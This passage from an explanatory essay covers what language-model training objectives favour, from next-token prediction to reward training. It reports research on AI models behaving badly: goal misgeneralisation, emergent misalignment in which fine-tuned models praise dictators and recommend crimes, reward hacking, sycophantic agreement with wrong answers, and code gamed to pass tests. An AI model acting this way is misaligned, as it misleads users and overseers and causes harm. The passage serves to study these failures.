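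The descriptions that mention the training data, D, are closest to what the training program did, but they don't define correct probabilities for new prompts. Under these descriptions, the correct probabilities are the frequencies with which each word follows the prompt in D, and a prompt that never occurs in D has no such frequencies. Most prompts longer than a sentence or two never occur there. The standard is also strange for long passages that do occur in D, because most occur only once. A model that minimised the training loss perfectly would therefore give the recorded next word a probability of 1 and reproduce the text verbatim.

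Whether the training objective sets a standard for new prompts matters to people who worry that a network could score well in training while learning some other aim, and then do badly by that objective when people use it. If it doesn't, GPT-3 can't do badly on new prompts in this sense, so the definition rules out the worry.

One reply is that the gap is real but harmless. GPT-3 received no training signal on text outside its data, and asking what signal it would have received means asking about a training run that never happened. Another reply is to ask instead what kind of network the developers hoped to get, and why training should have produced that network rather than a different one with the same loss.

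The description that mentions typical internet text does cover new prompts, because it treats D as a sample from something larger. But D is a sample from several larger populations, such as text written before 2020 and English text in general. If a prompt starts with a newspaper dateline from 2035, its continuation would probably be science fiction in text written before 2020, but might be news in English text in general. Both populations fit D, so training doesn't determine which one applies, and whoever judges GPT-3's continuation has to choose.

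### What the words leave out

Even with unlimited text, the words before a token rarely contain everything that led the writer to choose it. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, separates three distributions. The full distribution gives the chance of each next token *x* in light of both the text and the circumstances *z*, such as the facts and the writer's goals. The marginal distribution averages over those circumstances:

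*p*(*x* | text) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*(*x* | text, *z*) *p*(*z* | text)

The remaining distribution is the one the trained network outputs. With enough data and capacity, training on cross-entropy brings it to the marginal distribution. The marginal distribution equals the full distribution only if the text is sufficient, meaning that the circumstances add no information about the next token beyond the text.

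Corielli's example uses a source of 0s and 1s with a hidden state that can change over time, but the calculation is easier if the state stays fixed. Suppose the source is equally likely to alternate strictly or to toss a fair coin, and it has produced 01010. After the opening 0, an alternating source always produces 1010, and a coin does so with probability 1/16. The probability of alternation is therefore 16/17, or 0.94, and the best prediction gives 1 as the next digit a probability of 0.97. If a coin produced the string, the true probability is 0.5, and further training on such strings would not reveal this.

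Corielli calls the result "false authority" and the predictor overconfident. That is fair for the strings that came from a coin. But across all strings that begin 01010, the next digit is 1 in 97 per cent of cases, so the predictor is well calibrated, much as the hospital tool was for cost.

Raising the temperature doesn't help, because it flattens the probabilities without adding any information about the source. Outside evidence, such as a report from a database or a person, can help. In Corielli's model, a report that the source is a coin makes a coin more probable than alternation only if the reporter's reliability exceeds the probability that the text gave to alternation, which here is 0.94. If the reporter is right 90 per cent of the time, alternation still has a probability of 0.64 after the report. With 99 per cent reliability, it has 0.14. The network must also have learned what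 such reports mean. Corielli suggests that programming suits language models because earlier code, tests and error messages put much of the relevant situation into the text.

The argument applies to any predictor with partial information, including a person. It implies that a base model estimates what tends to come next in texts like its prompt, averaged over the situations in which people write such texts.

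### A model of the writers

The missing circumstances include who is writing. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and that these inferences affect what the models write next.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia in which each article had a single author. A third of the articles came from authors who believed one set of statements, A, a third from authors who believed a different set, B, and a third from authors who believed everything in both. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels.

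Of the articles the network then generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and 36 per cent only with an author who believed both sets. A linear probe on the network's state partway through an article identified the type of author 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas replaced the starting state with the average state from A articles, the network produced A statements 89 per cent of the time. The author's type is a hidden state of the kind Shai and colleagues studied, and a predictor needs to track it because one A statement makes later B statements less likely.

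Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units indicated with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment. *I Predict Therefore I Am* gives a more general result. It models text as generated by hidden concepts, and under its assumptions, next-token training leads to internal states that roughly encode the logarithm of each concept's probability.

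The evidence is strongest for simple traits such as a reviewer's mood. Andreas quotes a sample that no author with consistent beliefs would write, in which someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died then says that she always made it for them. He also accepts that some text comes from automatic processes without intentions.

A network can model authors without sharing their beliefs. The encyclopedia network produced both A and B articles, and Andreas says it would be a mistake to look for the view of the network as a whole. He attributes beliefs to the author the network is modelling in a given text.

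### Simulators and simulacra

*Simulators* (2022), an essay the pseudonymous Janus wrote for the AI safety company Conjecture, describes base models using the same separation. Janus compares GPT-3 to the laws of physics, which govern a student who fails an exam but do not themselves fail it. The network is a simulator, a fixed rule for continuing text, and the characters and authors in the generated text are simulacra. A simulacrum can have a goal, such as a smuggler's plan to cross a border, but the same network could also continue the story from the side of the customs officer trying to stop the smuggler.

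Janus concludes that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own limit. Maia-2 is a modest example, since one network predicts the moves of both weak and strong chess players.

Some people describe GPT-3 as an agent whose only aim is to play roles, or to predict text correctly. Janus replies that an agent that aimed only to predict text correctly should try to make text easier to predict and should resist being switched off. Janus had seen no evidence of this behaviour in GPT-3, and GPT-3's training did not encourage it.

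Janus also doesn't think GPT-3 is an oracle, a system built to give true answers. Cross-entropy favours a realistic continuation whether or not it is true. If a prompt looks like a weak student's exam paper, the best prediction for the next answer may well be a wrong one.

The physics comparison has limits, some of which Conjecture's essay describes. A page of text leaves out most of the situation that produced it, which is Corielli's problem again. Several "laws" may also fit the training text equally well but predict different things about unfamiliar text. Above all, Janus assumes that the trained network does what the loss favours. The essay therefore mainly describes an ideal predictor and doesn't establish how close GPT-3 comes to one.

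### Predicting and imitating

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also rejects the word "simulator". He argues mainly that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes. The writer of one line might have picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633. A network that reads from left to right processes 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict 89. For primes with hundreds of digits, the multiplication is still easy, but the factoring is far beyond ordinary computers. An imitator could avoid factoring by choosing its own primes and writing a new line.

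A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. If a web page lists each code before the text it came from, a language model has to work backwards from the code to predict the text.

Human error is a more common case. Making a mistake takes no special skill, but predicting one requires knowing which mistake a particular person will make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. The chess experiments support him on this point, since weakening Stockfish did not make it better at predicting the moves of fairly weak players.

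Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs face a harder task than being human, and that they probably don't think as people do. Commenters accepted many of his examples but questioned what follows from them. One pointed out that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title calls the trained network a predictor. That claim needs further argument, because a network can fall short of its task in many ways. For example, a network that cannot factor 8,633 can spread its probability over several plausible primes, and the extra loss on a few rare lines barely raises its average loss.

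Another commenter objected that the lowest possible loss reveals little about what a network of limited size will achieve. A defender answered that the loss still favours improvement beyond human ability, even if no network reaches the minimum. This seems right, and is enough to refute the idea that a model of human text must stop at human level. But, as a further comment notes, the same is true of chess and most other tasks, so we learn little from it about language models in particular.

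Janus and Yudkowsky agree about the loss but disagree about how the network computes its predictions. Janus thinks of the network as running something like the person who is writing. Yudkowsky thinks it predicts the person's words by other means, as someone can predict how a flint will chip without resembling a flint. Two perfect predictors would output the same probabilities even if they worked in these two ways, so the dispute is about internal structure, and the Othello and taxi studies provide some methods for examining it.

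### A process of training and a way of thinking

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped the system with the system's own thoughts. Evolution shaped the human brain by favouring survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction.

Alexander admits that this comparison is slightly inaccurate, since evolution corresponds to the AI company, not the training algorithm. He thinks next-token prediction is closer to predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", and can later add without any sense of predicting.

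He illustrates what happens inside a language model with *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line in fixed-width text. If a line holds 40 characters and 35 are already used, a space and the word *planets* will not fit, so the next token should be a line break. The network receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. The study found that it represents the running count as a position on a curved shape in a low-dimensional space. Later steps twist this shape. A follow-up on other models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, reports that model size alone does not determine how well a model handles line breaks.

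Alexander's analogy works for these internal steps. A character count can lower the loss even if nothing in the network represents the loss or the idea of a next token.

The analogy with evolution is weaker for outputs, because pretraining compares every output with the token that came next, while evolution does not check a person's answer to a sum. A base model's output on existing text is a next-token prediction however the network computes it. Choosing a line break is also a prediction task, so the study shows that a prediction can involve an elaborate calculation, not that the network is doing something other than predicting. Claude 3.5 Haiku has had post-training, so the study alone can't establish that next-token training produced the mechanism.

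### Fixed text in training, new text in use

During pretraining, a network's predictions never become part of its input. If it favours *the* after "So long and thanks for" but the training text continues with *all*, the program computes the loss and then supplies *all* for the next prediction. This method is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, the program instead supplies whichever token the sampling rule picked, even if it is a bad one.

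In principle, accurate predictions of single tokens are enough for whole documents, because the probability of a document is a product of next-token probabilities:

*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub> | *x*₁, …, *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, analyse mathematically why models trained this way write coherent documents. But small errors add up. If a network's loss averages 0.01 above the minimum at each token, the excess over 1,000 tokens is 10, and the network gives a typical document about 1/22,000 of its true probability. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) also distinguishes a network's single prediction from the paragraph that comes from repeating it. Late in training, ECMWF feeds its weather networks their own outputs, but ordinary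 pretraining has no such stage.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that teacher forcing can cause a separate problem during training. For example, a hall might open onto ten corridors, each a row of five rooms, and a dataset might contain routes from the hall to a named room at the end of one corridor. Only the first step involves a choice. Teacher forcing always supplies the correct first room, so a network can get the other four steps right by naming the next room along. If it guesses the first room at random, it gets 82 per cent of steps right during training, but only a tenth of the routes it generates reach the goal. The paper describes a small planning task on which a transformer and Mamba, a network with a different architecture, both failed.

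Teacher forcing also means that an output cannot lower the loss by changing the text that follows. Suppose a story reaches a point where half of all copies continue with A and half with B. After A, the next word is always the same, while after B it is equally likely to be any of eight words. A network that raised A's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase its average loss at the fork from 0.69 to 1.20. Its loss on the following word would not fall, because the training text would still continue with B half the time. If the program instead scored the network on text the network had generated, always writing A would bring the loss to zero.

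Some generators do learn under the second kind of arrangement, such as the one in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Conjecture's essay mentions a GAN for anime pictures that always hides the characters' hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator can avoid them because it controls what it draws. A network that predicts a fixed picture has to predict any hands in it.

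### In what sense pretraining is short-sighted

People often call next-token prediction myopic, or short-sighted, because the loss covers one token at a time. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes several meanings of "myopic".

Pretraining doesn't favour models that are short-sighted in the sense of never taking the future into account, because the future often helps to predict the present. For example, working out how the opponent could reply helps to predict a strong chess player's move.

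Transformers devote some computation to predicting tokens beyond the next one. At each position, the network can read activations it computed at earlier positions, so gradient descent adjusts the earlier computations to help with later tokens too. After the words "The Eiffel Tower", for example, a model begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is probably *is*.

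A network with limited capacity may therefore lose a little accuracy on the next token if it gains more on later ones. The writer trained eight transformers with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and in four of them blocked gradients from passing back to earlier positions. Blocking the gradients harmed the larger networks more. The writer gives no figures and calls the experiments preliminary, so they are weak evidence.

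Pretraining is also short-sighted in that the network gets no benefit from the effects of its outputs, which the post calls consequence-blindness. One reader illustrates this with Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. A network has to output the tenth number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. The ninth number, 34, would help with the second answer, so the network could store it in the decimals of the first, as 55.0000000000034. But teacher forcing replaces that answer with 55 before the next step, so the extra digits only make the first prediction less accurate. The network can still prepare for the next step in its internal activations, which teacher forcing does not change.

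These facts about what training favours don't guarantee that a trained network ignores consequences, because a network with some other aim might have an equally low loss on the training text. A predictor that does ignore consequences can still produce harmful text. If it predicts the words of people who seek power, its output will describe or advance their plans.

### Predictions that change what they predict

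All of this assumes that the text already exists. Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the failure more likely.

Suppose publishing a forecast of *p* changes the true chance of an event to 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, which makes the true chance 0.5. Its average cross-entropy is 0.69, while a forecast of 0.04 averages only 0.46. The lower forecast is inaccurate, because it makes the true chance 0.13, but it has a lower loss because it makes the outcome much less uncertain. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, a forecaster can get the lowest loss by influencing the outcome.

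The result depends on how people train the forecaster. If analysts publish a forecast of 0.1, banks fail 18 per cent of the time. If they then fit the next forecast to that record and publish 0.18, the failure rate rises to 24 per cent. Repeating the process moves the forecast towards 0.5. The analysts treat the data as fixed at each stage, so nothing pushes them towards the steering forecast of 0.04.

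Language models can be part of such a loop when the text they generate enters later training data. Each round of pretraining still uses a fixed file, so it resembles the analysts' repeated fitting more than deliberate steering. But the target changes between rounds, and a model trained on enough generated text is partly a model of earlier models. Corielli notes that such text may preserve only a plausible continuation, with no connection to the circumstances that would have guided a human writer.

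*How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports that larger base models often begin to write as though a language model had produced the text, perhaps because generated text drifts away from the human text in the training data. Some readers reported the same experience, while others doubted it and asked for a reproducible test. If it does happen, the correct next token is unclear, because the model's own output would be part of what it was trying to predict.

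## A coin-seeking game agent and code-writing models: same training signal, different results

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it from screen pixels on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent that headed for the coin and an agent that just went right would have earned the same reward.

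This is a case of underdetermination, in which several models fit the training signal equally well. Researchers could tell the models apart in CoinRun just by moving the coin, whereas with the Othello and taxi networks they had to probe the activations or change the route.

### When the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the enemies and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but earns little reward because its behaviour serves some other goal.

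In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that picked at random among three rightward moves. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead came from avoiding monsters and other hazards. In one level, it jumped against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues are slightly more open to the coin having had an effect, because their agents missed it less often than a policy that could not see it.

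Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the error. An agent that only went right would still have earned almost perfect reward in training. If it happened to pick up the coin in 55 per cent of those levels, it would get 99.1 per cent of all the coins. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

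"Go right" was only one possible description of what the agents had learned. Their training method, PPO, uses a network with an actor output, which chooses moves, and a critic output, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were high near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. To test whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent walked straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The actor and the critic shared most of their network and were trained on the same rewards, but they learned different substitutes for the coin.

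In another game, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a maze. At test time the maze held a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the preference for colour must have come from something other than the reward, such as the network's design or the learning algorithm.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried to supply the missing information. Their program used 50 new levels without rewards to construct two candidate goals, roughly "reach the right" and "reach the coin", which the 100,000 training levels had not distinguished. A person chose between them with one yes-or-no answer, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The method is proprietary and the researchers were promoting it, so the figure needs independent checking.

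### Base objective and learned objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimiser and the objective it optimises the base objective. Training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans and ranks them by some objective. That objective could differ from the base objective, and inner alignment is the problem of making the two match.

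They also warn that a system isn't an optimiser just because its behaviour maximises something. A river, for example, reaches the sea without comparing routes. The CoinRun agent might likewise follow only a rule such as "move right unless something is in the way", with no plan or representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues report a "behavioral objective", the goal that best describes what the agent does, and say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

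The researchers propose a way to decide whether behaviour should be described in terms of goals. They compare how probable a path would be if it came from an agent heading for some square with how probable it would be if it came from a device that responds to whatever is directly in front of it. On a small grid, paths that led to the goal's old location got a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, while paths that mostly wandered at random got 0.07. However, these paths were generated by hand-written rules, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments such as CoinRun.

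The CoinRun network still counts as an agent in the sense used for the cart and the Go programs, because training selected its moves for their effect on reward. But that isn't enough to predict which effect it will produce when the coin is in a different place.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. In AlphaGo's reinforcement learning, the result of a game multiplied each parameter update but was not an input to the network. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would choose the reward alone over the pizza alone. A network can earn a lot of reward in training without having this preference.

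CoinRun fits Turner's argument, since the agents passed by the coin, the only thing that had ever earned them a reward. But it is limited evidence, because going right had always led to the reward in training, and agents trained on more varied levels did go for the coin. We can't tell whether those agents sought the coin or the reward, because they would act the same way in all these levels in either case.

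One objection is that the argument covers too few systems. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy without using a model of what each action will lead to. A program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the best one is designed to target predicted reward. The online forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when it is.

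Critics also point to language models that exploit flaws in the scoring of their work. But if an exploit earned reward during training, the updates would have strengthened it whether or not the network represented reward. A better test would offer such a model a high score with no task attached, in circumstances unlike its training. Part of the disagreement is about words, because a reinforcement learning algorithm does optimise reward, while Turner's claim is about the policy it produces.

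### Insecure code

Fine-tuning on example answers can cause a similar problem without any reward. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

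Control models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect. It also largely disappeared when the training answers contained the same flawed code but the requests presented it as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

Other researchers have reproduced the main result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it do worse on all six of the paper's benchmarks. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 on a general alignment test. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores in four model families. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on incorrect advice in other subjects, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously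 wrong ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) lists further studies that used other training methods, including Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task).

The starting model matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study in which fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on insecure code produced no emergent misalignment. In its own tests, models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

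None of the training examples included a question about dictators. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless could fit the examples as well as one that is harmful in general. The evidence suggests that training easily produces the generally harmful model because the network already contains much of what is required. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that was present before fine-tuning and seems to correspond to a harmful character learned in pretraining. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never seen the insecure code raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

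The form of the data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses made from the same content did.

### The same answers under a different instruction

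The security-course control suggests a general method. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to the training data an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, leave the answers unchanged, and remove the instruction after training.

Their simplest experiment used answers to school maths problems, rewritten in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these answers with a neutral instruction, a second with an instruction to respond in Spanish, and a third with an instruction to use capitals. They then tested all three with a prompt that mentioned neither trait.

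| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Respond in Spanish | **0.75** | 0.00 |
| Use capitals | 0.00 | **0.96** |

*Share of test responses with one trait but not the other. The copy trained under the neutral instruction learned both traits together.*

No training answer was in English, yet the second copy mostly answered in English capitals. (The wording of the test prompt mattered. When it did not also ask for concise answers, the share fell from 0.75 to 0.35.)

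The cross-entropy loss may explain this. Suppose the network gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.01 under a neutral instruction and 0.95 under an instruction to speak Spanish. The loss on that word is 4.6 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, and training pushes up the word's raw score in proportion to 0.99 and 0.05. The instruction therefore leaves training little to change about the language. The capitals are still improbable, so the network learns to use them. Tan and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms, saying that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

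The researchers tested the role of earlier learning with two invented characters. They first trained Qwen to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the instruction "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When the second stage used a general "helpful assistant" instruction instead, the model switched to German as Bob too. A model that skipped the first stage and was trained only on the second stage's German answers as Alice also spoke German as Bob. This last result is especially useful here, because the loss and second-stage data were the same as in the first test and only the starting weights differed.

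For emergent misalignment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions in three settings: insecure code, reward hacking, and harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned coding but not the flaws did not help, so the instruction's meaning mattered.

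Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on data with shortcuts much like CoinRun's. In one dataset, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had a high score and the others never did. Llama 3 8B learned to rely on this pattern and did badly when the researchers reversed it. Training with prompts that told the model to score reviews mentioning ambience higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. In another dataset, users proposed answers to maths problems and were always right, so agreeing with them worked as well as checking the answer. Training with prompts that said the user was correct usually made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers afterwards.

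In a coding experiment, all the training solutions passed the visible test without solving the general problem. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still solved more problems correctly than it had before training, perhaps because the solutions taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

Prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally work better (correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90), as the surprise explanation would predict. But in the coding experiment with Qwen 2, none of the prompts brought out the behaviour before training, and some still worked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that prompts meant to prevent emergent misalignment often fail to elicit it. Small wording changes also matter. For the maths users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond".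 The surprise explanation is therefore probably incomplete.

The method can also leave the trait in place for some prompts. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the security-course data gave some misaligned answers when the system prompt was "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", though the original model did not. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on insecure code mixed with harmless data seemed aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. They gave more of these answers as the share of insecure code rose.

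### Traits carried by lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait, which they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instructions about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal.

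Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect with GPT-4.1 and owls. After training on about 30,000 lists, the student named owls 25 per cent of the time, up from about 10 per cent.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. A toy network with one parameter, *w*, shows how it could happen. Suppose its output on a number task is 2*w*, its owl score is 3*w*, and both teacher and student start at *w* = 1. Raising the teacher's *w* to 1.1 to increase its owl score also changes its number output from 2 to 2.2. A student trained only to output 2.2 also ends up at *w* = 1.1, so its owl score rises from 3 to 3.3. In a different network, where the owl score is −3*w*, the same training on numbers would lower the score. Real networks have billions of parameters, but according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Cloud and colleagues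 prove that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial parameters in a direction aligned with the direction the teacher moved.

Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between models with independent starting points, which suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* has since reported that, in experiments with base models, transfer did not require the same initial weights, pretraining text, size or architecture. Transfer sometimes worked in only one direction, with no equal effect when teacher and student swapped roles.

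Nief and colleagues dispute how robust the effect is. They used LoRA, the method used to fine-tune Centaur. It trains only a small set of added parameters, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
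|---|---|---|---|
| Names Qwen | **50.4%** | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Names ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | **95.7%** |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

*How often a Qwen student mentioned wolves after learning from a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, at LoRA rank 32. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent.*

With cats and eagles, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers switched off the added parameters at the word "Qwen" in the prompt and left them on everywhere else. The students had learned the trait largely as a response to that word.

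The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong if the later results hold, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also found transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, when all its parameters were trained. But the two papers used different kinds of model, and Nief and colleagues' evidence that context matters does not depend on LoRA being necessary.

In either case, the training target is only a distribution over numbers. A student could match it equally well, as measured by the loss, by learning which digits the teacher favours or by acquiring the preference that led the teacher to favour them.

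### Is context just more data?

In several of these experiments, changing the instructions while keeping the target answers the same changed how the trained models behaved. Someone who thinks that the loss and the data determine the result can correctly reply that the instructions are part of the data. The estimand depends on the whole prompt, so flawed code requested for a course and flawed code given to an unsuspecting user are different datasets. Similarly, CoinRun with 2 per cent of its coins moved is a different training environment.

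The reply explains why a new instruction can change the outcome, but not why it leads to this particular outcome. The network was trained on Spanish answers in capitals under an instruction to speak Spanish, and those answers don't show what to do without that instruction. A network that switches to English when the instruction is removed could have the same training loss as one that continues in Spanish.

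Starting weights are harder to count as data. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, the weights differed because of an earlier round of training, so one could count that round, and pretraining, as part of the dataset. Much of the starting weights' effect would then come from earlier data. Other choices, such as LoRA rank, cannot be counted as data. When Nief and colleagues kept the prompt that names Qwen and changed only the rank, the student mentioned wolves 1 per cent of the time at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512.

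## Assistants trained by reward: predictors or agents

Companies make assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by pretraining a network on text, fine-tuning it on example answers, and then training it with rewards for what it writes. As of 2026, people who agree about these steps still disagree about whether to call the result a text predictor with some post-training or a reward-trained model that began as a text predictor.

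The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* rejects the description of assistants as predictors because training a next-token predictor is only the first step in making an assistant. The next step it mentions is instruction tuning, which is a weak reason by itself because the loss is still cross-entropy and every example still contains a correct next token. Dalvi (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, counts instruction tuning as next-token prediction and argues that the real change comes with reward.

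### Tokens with no recorded answer

*Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) compares pretraining and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, as Lambert defines it, a scoring function gives a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the problem is to compute 17 × 24. In pretraining, the text might continue "17 × 20 is 340", and the loss depends on the probability the network gave to those exact tokens. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the network writes several solutions, one starting with 17 × 20 and another with 24 × 10. A program checks only whether each ends with 408. If both do, training makes the tokens of both more probable. No reference text specifies which step should come first, so there is no true next token to predict.

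McGoldrick accepts that the finished system still outputs one token at a time, and calls "next-token predictor" incomplete rather than strictly wrong. The Hacker News user gwerbin agrees that the result is a policy but thinks the old description still works, because the network takes in the tokens so far and outputs a distribution for the next one, however its makers shaped that distribution, and statisticians commonly call any inference about future values of a series a prediction.

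This reply is correct about the mechanism. It uses "predict" in the broad sense that also covers a chess program's moves, so it doesn't show that the probabilities are estimates of anything. If a reward-trained network starts with 17 × 20 in 90 per cent of its solutions, that figure needn't match how often people start that way or how often the method succeeds.

A defender of the view that the network is a predictor could say that it predicts the next token of an especially good text. The only such texts available to check it against are those that the network wrote and the checker accepted. The mathematics of the reward determines whether "prediction of a good text" can have a more exact meaning.

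### Cross-entropy as a policy gradient

AlphaGo's two training rules differed only in who had played the move and in whether the result of the game multiplied the step. The same comparison works for text. For a network that gives the token *a* the probability π(*a*), the average steps are

pretraining: E<sub>*a* from the data</sub> [∂ log π(*a*) / ∂θ]

reward training: E<sub>*a* from the network</sub> [*r*(*a*) × ∂ log π(*a*) / ∂θ]

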